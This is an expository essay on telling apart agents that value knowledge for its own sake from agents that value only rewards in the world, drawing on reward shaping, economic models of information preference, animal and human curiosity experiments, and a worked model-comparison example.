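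Heinonen and colleagues remark that one cannot always tell the policies apart by eye. They also let the near-optimal searcher fly and calculated at each step what every other rule would have done with the same belief. An analyst who has reconstructed an agent's beliefs can make the same comparison.

### When the episode ends

If the problem stops after N steps, the cancellation is incomplete. Grześ shows that the bonuses then add up to

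γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

and the last state s_N depends on what the agent did. In his example, one final state brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and another brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.95, the shaped rewards for entering them are 109.5 and 950, so the agent heads for the wrong one.

With minus the entropy as the potential, the leftover term is a penalty for ending the episode uncertain. If the hidden-bit problem ends after ten steps, an agent that looks collects 0.693 and an agent that never looks collects 0.278, so a bonus that did not affect optimal behaviour in the endless problem now favours looking by 0.415. Grześ sets the potential of the last state to zero, so that the final step adds a reward equal to the remaining entropy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses a potential of this kind for curiosity bonuses. An agent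 that learned to act optimally under such a bonus would show no sign of curiosity, even though it was trained with a curiosity bonus.

Without discounting, information gain is a bonus of the cancelling form, so over a whole episode it rewards only certainty at the end. The 37 points per nat that the analyst wrongly inferred from the agent with the underrated sensor was a reward for final certainty in this sense. Whether such a reward affects behaviour depends on what counts as the end. When the Tiger agent opens a door, it finds out where the tiger is. If the reward includes that discovery, the final entropy is zero however little the agent listened, and an agent rewarded for information behaves exactly like one rewarded only for the prize.

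A planner that looks only n steps ahead chooses as though the problem ended after n steps, so the leftover term reappears with n in place of N. In the hidden-bit problem, planners with the cancelling bonus prefer looking to not looking by 0.658 when they plan one step ahead, 0.415 at ten steps and 0.053 at fifty.

Eck and colleagues used this effect on purpose. Their agent had to check rocks of unknown quality, collect the good ones and leave the grid for a guaranteed reward of 10. Planners with short horizons tended to leave too early. They earned much more of the original reward when given a potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving. Slides for *Information Particle Filter Tree Algorithm for Continuous POMDPs* (2020) explain that certainty is a good stand-in for rewards beyond the horizon because negative entropy and the optimal value function are both convex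 over beliefs and have similar shapes.

Training can also break the equivalence, because the theorem covers optimal behaviour, not what an algorithm finds in practice. Heinonen and colleagues added a cancelling bonus for being close to the source. On their large grid they could not get comparable policies without it, but on grids of about 100 points it was unnecessary and even harmful. So a bonus that cannot change the best policy may still change a trained agent's competence, though not its goal.

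### Valuing knowledge for exactly what it is worth

The potential can be any function of the belief, including the optimal value function V*. In the example with two doors and a sign, V* is 0.9 at even odds and 1 when the agent knows the right door. With V* as the potential, no discounting and a potential of zero after a door opens, the rewards become:

- Reading the sign earns 0, because the rise of 0.1 in potential offsets the walk.
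- Guessing at even odds earns −0.9 on average.
- Opening a door known to be right earns 0, because the agent gives back its potential of 1.

This agent receives reward for knowledge itself, but it behaves exactly like an agent that wants only the prize. When the left door is jammed, it ignores the sign, because knowing what the sign says no longer raises V*. Offering an agent useless information therefore reveals only whether it values knowledge beyond its usefulness. An agent that had come to value knowledge for itself in exact proportion to its usefulness would be indistinguishable from an ordinary agent in any experiment. Marklund and colleagues' agent failed by staying forever in a state that was useful only as a means to something else, because its reward added the value of that usefulness at every step and never subtracted it.

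### Any behaviour fits some belief

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the agent's beliefs. If the analyst must infer those too, the goal is much more ambiguous. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is more than any finite record of behaviour can show. The theorist looks for an imagined environment and a success event such that the system's behaviour makes the event as likely as possible to happen at least once. The environment represents what the system believes, and the success event represents its goal.

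McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic behaviour there is an environment and a goal for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In one simple example, the system permanently loses any chance of success as soon as it departs from that behaviour. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise an agent by its behaviour. In classical decision theory, the possible representations of a person's preferences differ only by simple transformations, but here they can be very different in character.

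Because the success event is a fact about the environment, the theorem implies that any deterministic agent that wants knowledge for its own sake behaves exactly like some agent that wants only something in the world and holds a suitable belief. Suppose an agent walks to the sign although the left door is jammed. It may value information, or it may want only the prize and think there is more than a 10% chance that the jam will give way, which makes the walk worthwhile. If the second explanation is right, the agent will try the left door when the sign points to it. If it never does, the analyst can propose another belief, for example that reading the sign makes the prize at least 6 percentage points more likely to be behind the right-hand door.

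An analyst who infers an agent's beliefs from its choices can also mistake part of its goal for a belief. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that wants to succeed at least once takes a first step. The step succeeds with probability 0.9, leading to situation X, and otherwise fails, leading to situation Y. The agent cannot tell which happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. A second success is worth nothing to this agent, so it always chooses B. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted its current action to succeed would conclude that it thought Y more likely than X, when it should give X a probability of 0.9.

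McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does, but they acknowledge as a limitation that their framework does not rank these attributions. An analyst can rank them with a prior, and can look for evidence about beliefs in the training history or inside the network. Observing behaviour in several tasks also helps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general why combining tasks narrows the set of possible rewards. But combining tasks narrows the possible combinations of beliefs and rewards only if the agent brings the same beliefs to each task. If the analyst can suppose a different mistaken belief in each task, adding tasks does not help.

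### Why uncertainty helps when the beliefs are known

Uncertainty makes inference easier under the opposite assumption, that the analyst knows the probabilities the agent acts on. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between two options, such as a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c, and right decisions have no loss. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. The analyst sees the probabilities and the decisions, and estimates c by looking for the probability at which the decisions switch.

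If the doctor sees enough patients whose probabilities lie near c, the analyst can find c as precisely as needed. The sufficient number of decisions is

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the chance of missing it, and p_c measures how often probabilities near c occur. If the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions fix c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

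If every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough to learn c, because any doctor treats the patients who are certainly ill and sends the others home, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any method of estimating c and any ε below 0.25, there is a value of c for which the estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time, however many decisions the method uses. Their other example is a government deciding whether to quarantine travellers who may carry a dangerous disease. The decision reveals how the government weighs freedom against public health if a traveller has symptoms and no test, but not if the traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test, since nobody would quarantine that person.

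The method still works if the doctor ignores part of the patient's record. If the analyst knows which part, the same number of decisions is enough. If not, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But the method does not tolerate unknown errors in the doctor's probabilities. A doctor who treats when the estimated risk reaches 10%, but always estimates the odds at half their true value, will start treating at a true risk of 18%. The analyst will report c = 0.18, so belief and reward are again jointly ambiguous.

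Valuing certainty does not affect an agent's decision if it will learn the same thing whatever it chooses. This is the case when the Tiger agent can only open a door or leave with nothing. It should open the door when it is at least 91% sure the door is safe, and this threshold stays the same if every payoff is ten times as large, so its decisions reveal only the ratio between the payoffs. Measuring how many points the agent would give up for a nat therefore requires other choices, in which it can trade points for information.

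### Wanting to know early or late

Economists have studied tastes for information through people's choices since the 1970s. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus asked when a person would care how early they learn an outcome, even if nobody could act on the news. In their theory, the value of a lottery today is the average of a function u, which depends on today's payment and on the value of the situation the person will face tomorrow. The person prefers to know early if u is convex in tomorrow's value and late if it is concave. If u is linear in that value, the timing doesn't matter.

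Suppose a coin toss will pay 1 or 0 tomorrow, and a person can hear the result tonight or wait. Let u(x) be the value tonight of expecting a payment of x. If u(x) = x², hearing tonight is worth the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.5² = 0.25. If u(x) = √x, hearing tonight is still worth 0.5 but waiting is worth 0.71. An ordinary discounted reward makes u a straight line, so both options are worth the same. If the person's beliefs are correct, a strict preference for early or late news that nobody can use therefore rules out such a reward.

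A preference for learning something sooner does not by itself show a goal about knowledge. A person with Kreps–Porteus preferences cares only about news that affects the value of the future, and would ignore a coin flip with no money on it. An agent with an entropy penalty gains from learning any hidden fact the penalty covers. If a hidden bit will be revealed after ten steps, an agent with a penalty of 0.05 per nat will give up as much as 0.278 in reward to see it immediately, whether or not anything depends on the bit.

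### Hope, dread and the choice of sources

In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy included feelings about the future in the utility function. In their model, a person's utility in the first of two periods depends on what happens then and on the probabilities the person currently gives to outcomes in the second. Suppose p is the probability of bad news. If dread gives a utility of −p², the person avoids a free test, because at even odds ignorance is worth −0.25 and the test is worth −0.5 on average. If dread gives −√p, the person wants the test, because ignorance is worth −0.71 and the test is still worth −0.5. The model can explain why people refuse information that no ordinary goal would lead them to refuse. In a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues, 46% of people whose blood had been sent for genetic testing related to breast cancer risk declined to hear the results.

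In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) assume that a person updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the source with the highest average utility u over the beliefs it may produce. Someone who wants information only to choose better actions also fits this model, since u can be the expected reward from the best action at each belief. So the choice of sources alone cannot show whether a convex u reflects a taste for certainty or a practical decision the person will make later. To tell which, the analyst has to know what the person can do with the information.

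Their first result is that adding any linear function of the belief to u changes no choice between sources. Under Bayes' rule the average of the new beliefs is always the old belief, so a linear term has the same average whichever source the person consults. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. The first shortens life but leaves its quality high, and the second does the reverse. Let z be the probability that the patient has the first. A patient with utility z² likes to believe it is the first disease, and one with utility (1 − z)² likes to believe it is the second. The two functions differ by 1 − 2z, which is linear. At z = 0.8, a perfect test raises the average utility by 0.16 for both patients, and they also agree about every other test at every other belief.

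The converse of the shaping theorem leaves room for this exception. Because the analyst knows something about how beliefs move, there are further rewards that behaviour cannot reveal. If the agent can only observe, its choices cannot reveal a wish that the tiger be on the left, because that reward is linear in the agent's belief. They can reveal a wish to be 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, because no linear term turns that reward into its mirror image, a wish to be 85% sure that it is on the right. If the agent can also change the state, linear terms affect its choices again, as with the keeper who lights the stove.

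The other results rule out behaviour that looks like a product of hope and fear. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that a patient who prefers a perfect test to every other source when almost sure of being healthy must prefer it at every belief. Adding a linear term to u can make it zero at each certainty without changing any choice, so a perfect test is always worth zero. For any doubtful belief x, some imperfect test takes a patient who is close enough to certain of being healthy either to certainty or to x. The patient prefers the perfect test to this one, so u(x) cannot be above zero. Since this holds for every x, no test is ever worth more than the perfect one. The same argument works in reverse for someone who always ranks the perfect test last.

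The model also cannot describe a student who, whenever good work is more likely than not, prefers a lenient thesis adviser to an honest one and an honest one to a tough one. A lenient adviser sometimes praises bad work, so praise leaves the student hopeful but unsure. To prefer the lenient adviser to the honest one, the student must value being in that state more than finding out the truth, on average. But a tough adviser sometimes criticises good work, so criticism will leave a student who started out very hopeful in the same state. Under the model, that student should prefer the tough adviser to the honest one.

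The table applies these results to an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, has a correct model and cannot change the hidden state.

| Attitude to free information | Ordinary goal | Some reward over beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | Possible | Possible |
| Refuses all of it | Impossible | Possible, such as a reward for uncertainty |
| Accepts proof but sometimes refuses weak evidence | Impossible | Possible, such as a certainty threshold |
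| Wants a perfect test when probably healthy and avoids it when probably ill | Impossible | Impossible |
| Prefers a lenient adviser to an honest one, and an honest one to a tough one | Impossible | Impossible |

The limits in the last two rows arise only when we observe choices at many different starting beliefs. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that earlier work on patients and doctors, including a 2004 paper by Caplin and Leahy, held the starting belief fixed and so did not encounter them.

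They consider three ways to explain the impossible attitudes: a rule other than expected utility, a utility that depends on the old belief as well as the new one, and updating that departs from Bayes' rule. They argue for the third. Information gain depends on the old belief, but it does not explain the attitudes, because the old entropy is the same whichever source the agent consults. An analyst who sees a network seek a perfect test at one belief and avoid it at another therefore has reason to check how the network updates its beliefs before proposing another reward.

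## Designing tests that separate goals about knowledge from goals about the world

Some goals about knowledge never show in behaviour, but the others lead to different choices from goals about the world if an experimenter controls what an agent can learn and what it can do with that information. The basic tool is non-instrumental information, which the agent can't use in any later action. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wanting to know the outcome of a future event that nobody can change. But an agent may also seek useless information out of habit, by mistake or because it likes surprises, so a good test has to rule out these explanations.

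### Six rules

Suppose an agent opens doors for prizes, and after each game it can give up some points to lift the lid of a device and look inside. The experimenter has five of these devices. They look alike from outside, but the agent knows from experience what each one contains. Three hold a ball whose colour the experimenter draws afresh for every game, and nothing else depends on that colour.

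Five agents receive these offers. The first wants only the prize. The second values information about the ball at 0.5 points per nat. The third has a habit of lifting lids and values lifting one at 0.3 points, whatever is inside. The fourth wants surprise and values prediction error at 0.5 points per nat. The fifth wants to feel sure and values a rise in its own confidence at 0.5 points per nat, whether or not the evidence supports it. The table gives the most points each would give up.

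| Under the lid | Prize only | Information | Habit | Surprise | Feeling sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball that is always red | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A ball with two equally likely colours | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A ball with eight equally likely colours | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| A lamp that flashes one of eight colours at random | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0 |
| A note that always reads "the ball is certainly red", beside a sealed box with eight possible colours | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.04 |

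No single device identifies the agent that wants information, but the five together do.

Each design rule removes one rival explanation. The experimenter offers information that no later action can use, so that the agent cannot want it as a means to something else. This works only if the agent knows the information is useless, which is hard to ensure. An agent that reads the sign when one door is jammed may think the door could still open. The experimenter can make the agent less likely to believe the information could be useful by offering it after the game is over and drawing a new colour each time.

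The experimenter also deducts points for looking, because an agent that wants only the prize has no reason to refuse a look that loses it nothing. If that agent is Boltzmann-rational, it will lift the lid half the time when there is no deduction. A small deduction may not be enough to deter it. With c = 5, it still looks 38% of the time when the deduction is 0.1 points, compared with 77% for the agent that values information and faces the two-colour ball. When the deduction is 1 point, the agent that wants only the prize looks less than 1% of the time. It is best to try many deductions and find the one at which the agent looks half the time, which estimates how many points the look is worth to it.

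Varying how much the agent can learn from the device helps distinguish an agent that values information from one that values the act of looking. An agent that values information should pay more when the entropy of the ball's colour is higher, even if the device itself does not change. If one of two colours comes up 90% of the time instead of 50%, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, and this agent should pay only 0.16 points. An agent that only wants to pass a certainty threshold would pay the same for two equally likely colours as for eight, so the way the price changes with entropy also helps to identify which belief-dependent reward the agent has.

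*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* shows how this rule exposes a habit. Ten monkeys could look inside tubes that held food. They looked in 82% of trials when they could not tell where the food was, and in 44% when it was obvious. But one monkey, Yubisashi, looked in 94% of the uncertain trials and 89% of the obvious ones, so its looking hardly depended on what it already knew. The results show that the other monkeys responded to uncertainty, but because the information was useful in this experiment, they don't show that the monkeys valued knowledge for itself.

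The lamp is the device that looks the same but shows noise. It has no colour until the lid opens, so there is no hidden fact to learn. The experimenter should first let the agent use the lamp often enough to learn that it is random. If the agent keeps paying to use the lamp after that, it wants surprise or variety. As with the noisy screen, though, an agent rewarded for information gain would also pay if its reward counted the flash as part of the hidden state.

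False certainty is the rule with the least precedent in animal research. The agent can become sure by a route it has reason to distrust, such as the note. A finer version uses two witnesses who report which of two colours a ball is. One hesitates but is right 85% of the time, so its report gives 0.270 nats of information. The other always sounds certain but is right only 60% of the time, so its report gives 0.020 nats. An agent that wants certainty supported by evidence should give up about 13 times as much to hear the hesitant witness. If an agent prefers the confident one, the experimenter should let it bet on the colour after each report. Heavy bets on what the confident witness reports would mean that the agent misjudges that witness's accuracy, not that it wants unfounded confidence.

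Finally, the experimenter changes the task so that a habit of looking is no longer rewarded. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* did this with a machine that only some objects activated. The monkeys regularly put objects on it when they might get a grape for doing so. They stopped when testing an object no longer brought food at once, even though they could have learned from the test which object to choose on the next trial. Their earlier testing was therefore weak evidence that they wanted to know how the machine worked. In one experiment, though, they also failed to learn from their own tests, and an animal that learns nothing from looking cannot be expected to give anything up in order to look.

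With a trained network, the change has to come without further training, which would discourage needless looking whatever its motive.

### Monkeys that pay for news

*Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes* (Wang and Hayden, 2019) sets out similar criteria for whether animals have anything like human curiosity. An animal counts as curious only if it gives up reward to obtain information, the information brings no immediate instrumental or strategic benefit, and the amount of reward the animal will give up depends systematically on how much information is available.

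Earlier experiments had met parts of this standard. According to *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, people and many species of mammals and birds choose options that signal what is coming, even when the signal can't change the outcome and choosing it requires a considerable sacrifice. In research involving the University of Rochester, rhesus macaques chose between gambles that revealed the result at once and gambles that revealed it later. Benjamin Hayden compared this to choosing a scratch card over a lottery drawn after the evening news, when the money would arrive at the same time either way. According to innovations-report's *Curious Monkeys Share Our Thirst for Knowledge*, the monkeys accepted winnings up to 25% lower to find out early.

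In another task, two monkeys saw a cue that gave the probability of a reward. During the next 1.5 seconds, they could uncover a second cue by keeping their eyes on the mask that hid it. A second later they either received the reward or didn't, regardless of what they had done. *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* found that their interest in the second cue varied with both the uncertainty and the probability of reward.

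Monkeys might uncover the cue because they wrongly think they must do so to get the reward. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* tested this in a similar task, using the monkeys' licking as a separate measure of belief. They began licking about 800 milliseconds before the expected outcome rather than when the cue appeared, so they had not confused the cue with the reward. When the first cue left the odds at 50%, they licked at an intermediate rate if they had not uncovered the second cue, more if it had brought good news, and less if it had brought bad news.

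The other rival explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that often precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. A monkey that enjoys seeing the signal for juice, and doesn't equally dislike the signal for no juice, will give something up to see the signals even if it places no value on knowing. The monkeys in the licking study sometimes uncovered the second cue when the first had already settled the outcome, and a wish to reduce uncertainty can't explain that.

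Wang and Hayden avoided this problem by offering macaques information about counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Because the monkeys could no longer win those rewards, the information did not predict any coming reward. They still gave up some of their liquid reward for it, and they gave up more when it was more informative, as measured by its entropy. This behavior met Wang and Hayden's criteria for curiosity.

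Counterfactual feedback can still be useful if the same options return. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* describes a task in which macaques that saw the result of the option they had not chosen used it to update their preferences and chose more accurately afterwards. An experimenter can remove this use by redrawing the options each time, but a monkey that has benefited from such feedback all its life may keep looking for it. The second of the three criteria rules out a present use for the information but not a past one.

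The finding also depends on the task. In *For the Sake of Curiosity*, Haseltine (2023) gave people, rhesus macaques and capuchins a different counterfactual task, and only the people collected the information more often than chance.

Young children's searches for counterfactual information don't fit a simple reward for certainty. FitzGibbon, Moll and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual curiosity in preschool children*, found that children aged 4 and 5 looked for it more often after bad outcomes than after good ones. According to the review *Counterfactual curiosity*, they turned over cards they could have picked and ignored decoys that had never been available. A hidden decoy is as uncertain as a hidden card of the same kind, so an agent penalised for all its uncertainty would want to see both. The children seem to have been interested in their own choices. This is a reason for tests to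 vary what the useless information is about, as well as how much of it there is.

None of this behaviour requires an animal to think about its own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative metacognition*, argue that animals search for information because of a motivation like curiosity, which involves questions about the environment, rather than because they monitor their own uncertainty. Similarly, an agent with a belief-dependent reward can act to lower the entropy of its belief without having any belief about that entropy.

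### People in a maze with a noisy room

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a noisy screen into a task for people. Participants moved through an environment of 61 pictures by clicking one of three discs under each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, two were traps that sent people back to the start of the path, and three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 formed a noisy region. From the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to a random picture in that region. Once there, one disc always led back, and the other two led to another random picture.

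The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed the results of 57. Each had to find a goal five times. The researchers told them three goals existed, but arranged the odds so that in practice each person would find the same one every time. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

This tests whether people explore even when exploring is useless. After the first success, people who had earned 2 francs had a good reason to keep searching, since they knew better goals existed, while people who had earned 4 francs had already found the best one. The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the noisy region, but some of the 4-franc group also kept exploring it. The 2-franc group's search times did not shrink over the later rounds, though the evidence for no change was modest (a Bayes factor of 3.7).

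Poor learning does not easily explain this. Afterwards, the participants drew a map of the connections between some of the pictures. For any given link on the path to the goal, at least 75% of them drew it correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the entire path.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to the clicks. All four combined a learner that pursued money with an incentive to explore, and differed only in the incentive:

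- Novelty rewards reaching pictures that have appeared rarely.
- Information gain rewards changes in the person's estimate of where each disc leads.
- Surprise rewards reaching a picture that the person did not expect after that click.
- The last model has no separate reward for exploring and starts with optimistic expectations about money.

Modirshanechi and colleagues define a picture's novelty as −ln p, where p = (1 + the number of times the picture has appeared) / (1 + the number of known pictures + the total number of appearances). If a person knows 39 pictures and has seen 160 appearances, a picture seen once has a novelty of ln 100 = 4.61, and one seen 19 times has a novelty of ln 10 = 2.30. In the noisy region, visits are spread over 50 pictures, so each stays fairly novel, whereas information gain about the discs fades. Old counts also decay in the model, so a picture becomes novel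 again if it has not appeared for a while.

The researchers compared the models by fitting each to two-thirds of the participants and using it to predict the clicks of the remaining third. The novelty model explained most people's clicks best, both overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, while guessing would predict 33%. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) had already found that novelty drove people's exploration before they first found a reward, while surprise made them learn faster.

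Like the visit-count bonus, novelty is not a function of the belief, so the reward that the winning model attributes to people is not belief-dependent. If the researchers had left novelty out, information gain would probably have come first, and they might have concluded that people explore to learn. The result depends on the hypothesis class, as do the inferences about the Tiger agent.

The study also has limits as a test of what people want. Exploring took participants only time and clicks, and the researchers did not vary how much it took. The models have about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues think the best model summarizes the clicks well but may not match how people decide.

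Two of their precautions are worth copying. Before trusting the comparison, they simulated participants following each model and checked that the method identified the right model, which it always did with 60 of them. They also designed the environment so that the models would predict different behavior. Without the maze's noisy region, every intrinsic reward would have helped people avoid the traps and find the goal. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) has since automated the design step with a program that generates environments varying in size, randomness and connections, and can pick out those in which agents with different rewards behave most differently.

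Their simulations also suggest why experiments have reached different conclusions about whether curiosity is driven by novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment. The best reward depends on the environment and the purpose of exploring. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every state and for learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. A test in one environment may therefore show which reward works best there rather than what the subject wants in general.

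### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older play for up to 20 minutes without an aim or a score. They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 training runs per kind. One received a reward inspired by information gain, another a reward for visiting varied states, and the third a reward for achievements in the game, such as making a tool.

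The researchers scored everyone's play on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Entropy here measures how varied the visited states were, not the player's uncertainty, and empowerment measures control over what happens next. They calculated information gain from counts, taking the information from performing an action n times in one state to be ln(1 + n).

People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, while information gain had no significant link with success. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions that do nothing. Under their formula, trying ten useless actions once each gives 10 × ln 2 = 6.93, while using one helpful action ten times gives ln 11 = 2.40. The children gained as much information as the adults but were less successful. Information gain's failure to predict progress is therefore partly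 a result of the formula, and doesn't show that people don't want to learn. The researchers acknowledge that the results also depend on how they grouped similar states.

The agents provide a check that human data cannot, because the researchers knew what had rewarded them. The scores were a poor guide to those rewards, and classifying the agents by score would have got at least one of them wrong. Agents trained to visit varied states had lower entropy than the other trained agents. Agents trained only for achievements matched those with the information-gain reward on entropy and empowerment, though they scored lower on information gain.

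Crafter is a realistic setting, but it breaks most of the design rules. Nearly anything a player learns may be useful later, looking carries no separate penalty, and the experimenter does not control how much there is to learn. Experiments in Crafter can show which kinds of exploration go with success, but that does not establish what the players want.

### From animals to trained networks

For language models, the closest test concerns useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed solutions to tasks where language-model agents would come across them. Agents in several domains consistently found these unexpected and highly relevant solutions, then systematically ignored them. Better prompts, different tools and more room for reasoning helped, but even in combination did not fix the problem. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of similar tasks made the agents less responsive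 to such information. The paper concludes that current agents use their environment to fetch what they expect and do not revise their plans in response to what they find.

An agent may refuse useless information for reasons unrelated to whether it values knowledge. It may not notice the offer, may not understand what it must give up, or may follow its plan whatever it sees. A refusal is informative only if the same agent accepts useful information when it must give up little and declines when it must give up too much. The experimenter should therefore begin with useful offers and move to useless ones only if the agent responds sensibly.

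An experimenter could offer a language model useless information after it has submitted its final answer to a programming task. The model could open a file that reveals some hidden fact, but it would lose points for doing so. Its training data includes a lot of text about curious people and helpful assistants, so it may open the file to imitate them, or because it takes the offer as a hint that it should. Describing the same choice in several ways, including some that discourage looking, would help separate these explanations from a stable preference for knowing.

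We can't infer from the animal results whether a trained network will give up reward for information. Evolution and a lifetime of learning produced the macaque's interest in news, and a network has had neither. The evidence doesn't transfer reliably from one primate to another, or from one counterfactual task to the next. A thirsty monkey also already values juice, whereas a network values points only if training has made it act to get them. Human curiosity is a partial exception, since a language model trained on human writing may reproduce some of it.

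The methods from animal research carry over to networks, and so do the confounds researchers have already found: conditioned reinforcement, misunderstood rules, information that turns out to be useful, and attraction to novelty. Learning and selection for practical success have also produced animals that give up rewards for useless information. This makes the same outcome in a network more plausible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

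Networks also allow tests that are impossible with animals. A monkey has to learn the task over many rewarded trials, and may come to like the signals in the process. An experimenter can save a network's state and offer each copy the signals once, in exchange for a set amount of reward, so that no copy learns from an earlier offer. If 1,000 copies get the same offer and half accept, the standard error of the acceptance rate is 1.6 percentage points.

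The experimenter can also train two networks from the same starting weights in the same way, except that one also receives a reward for certainty or learning. If only the network with the extra reward gives something up to learn the ball's colour, and this difference recurs in several such pairs, the extra reward is the likely cause.

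## Fitting and comparing the three kinds of reward, with a worked example

A test records the agent's choices, such as how often it gave something up to see information it could not use. The analyst fits a model of each kind of reward to these choices and compares the results to judge which goal explains them best.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the general scheme. A planner turns parameters, such as a reward, a discount factor and a model of the world, into predicted behaviour. The analyst fixes some of the parameters by assumption and estimates the others from the data. Some assumptions are necessary to infer anything useful about an agent from its behaviour. But most work on inverse reinforcement learning has assumed that the agent sees everything, knows how its world works and plans perfectly, which Jarrett and colleagues consider too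 strict for understanding real decisions. Their catalogue of planners includes one whose utility may depend on the agent's internal state, which covers belief-dependent rewards.

Comparing the three kinds of reward takes five steps:

1. Write each kind as a formula with free weights, such as w points for each nat of information gain.
2. For each setting of the weights, calculate the value of every action at every belief the agent held when it chose.
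3. Turn the values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the choices the agent made. The sum is the log-likelihood, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.
4. Find the weights with the highest log-likelihood, and subtract a penalty for each weight.
5. Use the fitted weights to predict choices in situations that the fit did not include.

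### A look that costs 0.3

In an invented experiment, an agent can give up 0.3 points to switch on a screen that shows a hidden bit. The agent can't use the bit in any later action. The analyst has already reconstructed the agent's beliefs. In one condition, the agent thinks both values are equally likely, so its uncertainty is 0.693 nats. In another, it is 90% sure of the value, so its uncertainty is 0.325 nats. In the third, there is no hidden bit, and the screen shows random noise. Each condition has 20 trials.

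The agent is Boltzmann-rational with a precision c of 5. The analyst measured c from choices between known sums of points, where all three kinds of reward predict the same behaviour. At that precision, the agent chooses 0.3 points over nothing 82% of the time.

If seeing the screen is worth v to the agent, the probability that it looks is

1 / (1 + exp(−5(v − 0.3)))

The world-state reward gives v = 0, since the bit is useless. Information gain with a weight of 1 gives v = 0.693, 0.325 and 0 in the three conditions. An observation reward of 0.5 points for a lit screen gives v = 0.5 in all three. At even odds, an agent with the information-gain reward has a net gain of 0.693 − 0.3 = 0.393 from looking. Since exp(5 × 0.393) is 7.14, it looks with probability 7.14 / 8.14 = 0.88.

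| | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.9 | Noise screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-state reward | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Information gain, weight 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Lit screen, 0.5 points | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Looks in 20 trials | 17 | 11 | 4 |

At even odds, the agent looked 17 times and declined 3 times. Under information gain, the log-likelihood of those 20 choices is 17 × ln 0.877 + 3 × ln 0.123 = −2.2 − 6.3 = −8.5. The other entries in the next table are calculated the same way, and totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

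| Log-likelihood | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.9 | Noise screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-state reward | −29.5 | −20.5 | −10.0 | −60.1 |
| Information gain, weight 1 | −8.5 | −13.8 | −10.0 | −32.3 |
| Lit screen, 0.5 points | −9.3 | −15.3 | −22.3 | −46.8 |

Information gain fits best. Its total is 14.5 higher than the lit screen's, which makes the data about 1.9 million times as probable under information gain. Most of that difference comes from the 20 noise-screen trials. Without them, the totals are −22.3 for information gain and −24.5 for the lit screen, a difference of 2.2, and the data are about 9 times as probable under information gain.

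A factor of 9 is too small to overcome a strong prior. Suppose the analyst initially thought a liking for lit screens was 1,000 times as likely as a taste for information. The first two conditions would reduce that ratio to about 107, and the noise trials would then reverse it, making the taste for information about 1,900 times as likely.

Leaving out the noise screen also makes a wrong conclusion by chance more likely. If the agent valued information at 1 point per nat, the first two conditions alone would favour the lit-screen reward in about 10% of experiments of this size. Including the noise trials would reduce that to well under 1%.

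### Fitting the weights and paying for them

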